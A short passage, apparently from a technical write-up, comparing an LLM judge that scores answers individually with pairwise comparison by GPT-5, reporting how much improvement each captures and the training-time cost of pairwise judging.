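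Landesberg used a judge to choose the best answer rather than to train a policy. The judge's choices captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have achieved over random ones. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking GPT-5 which was better reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the improvement captured from 21% to 61%. Direct comparison is slow in training, however, because a group of eight answers contains 28 pairs. Training policies this way took Liu and colleagues about six times as long as scoring each answer separately.
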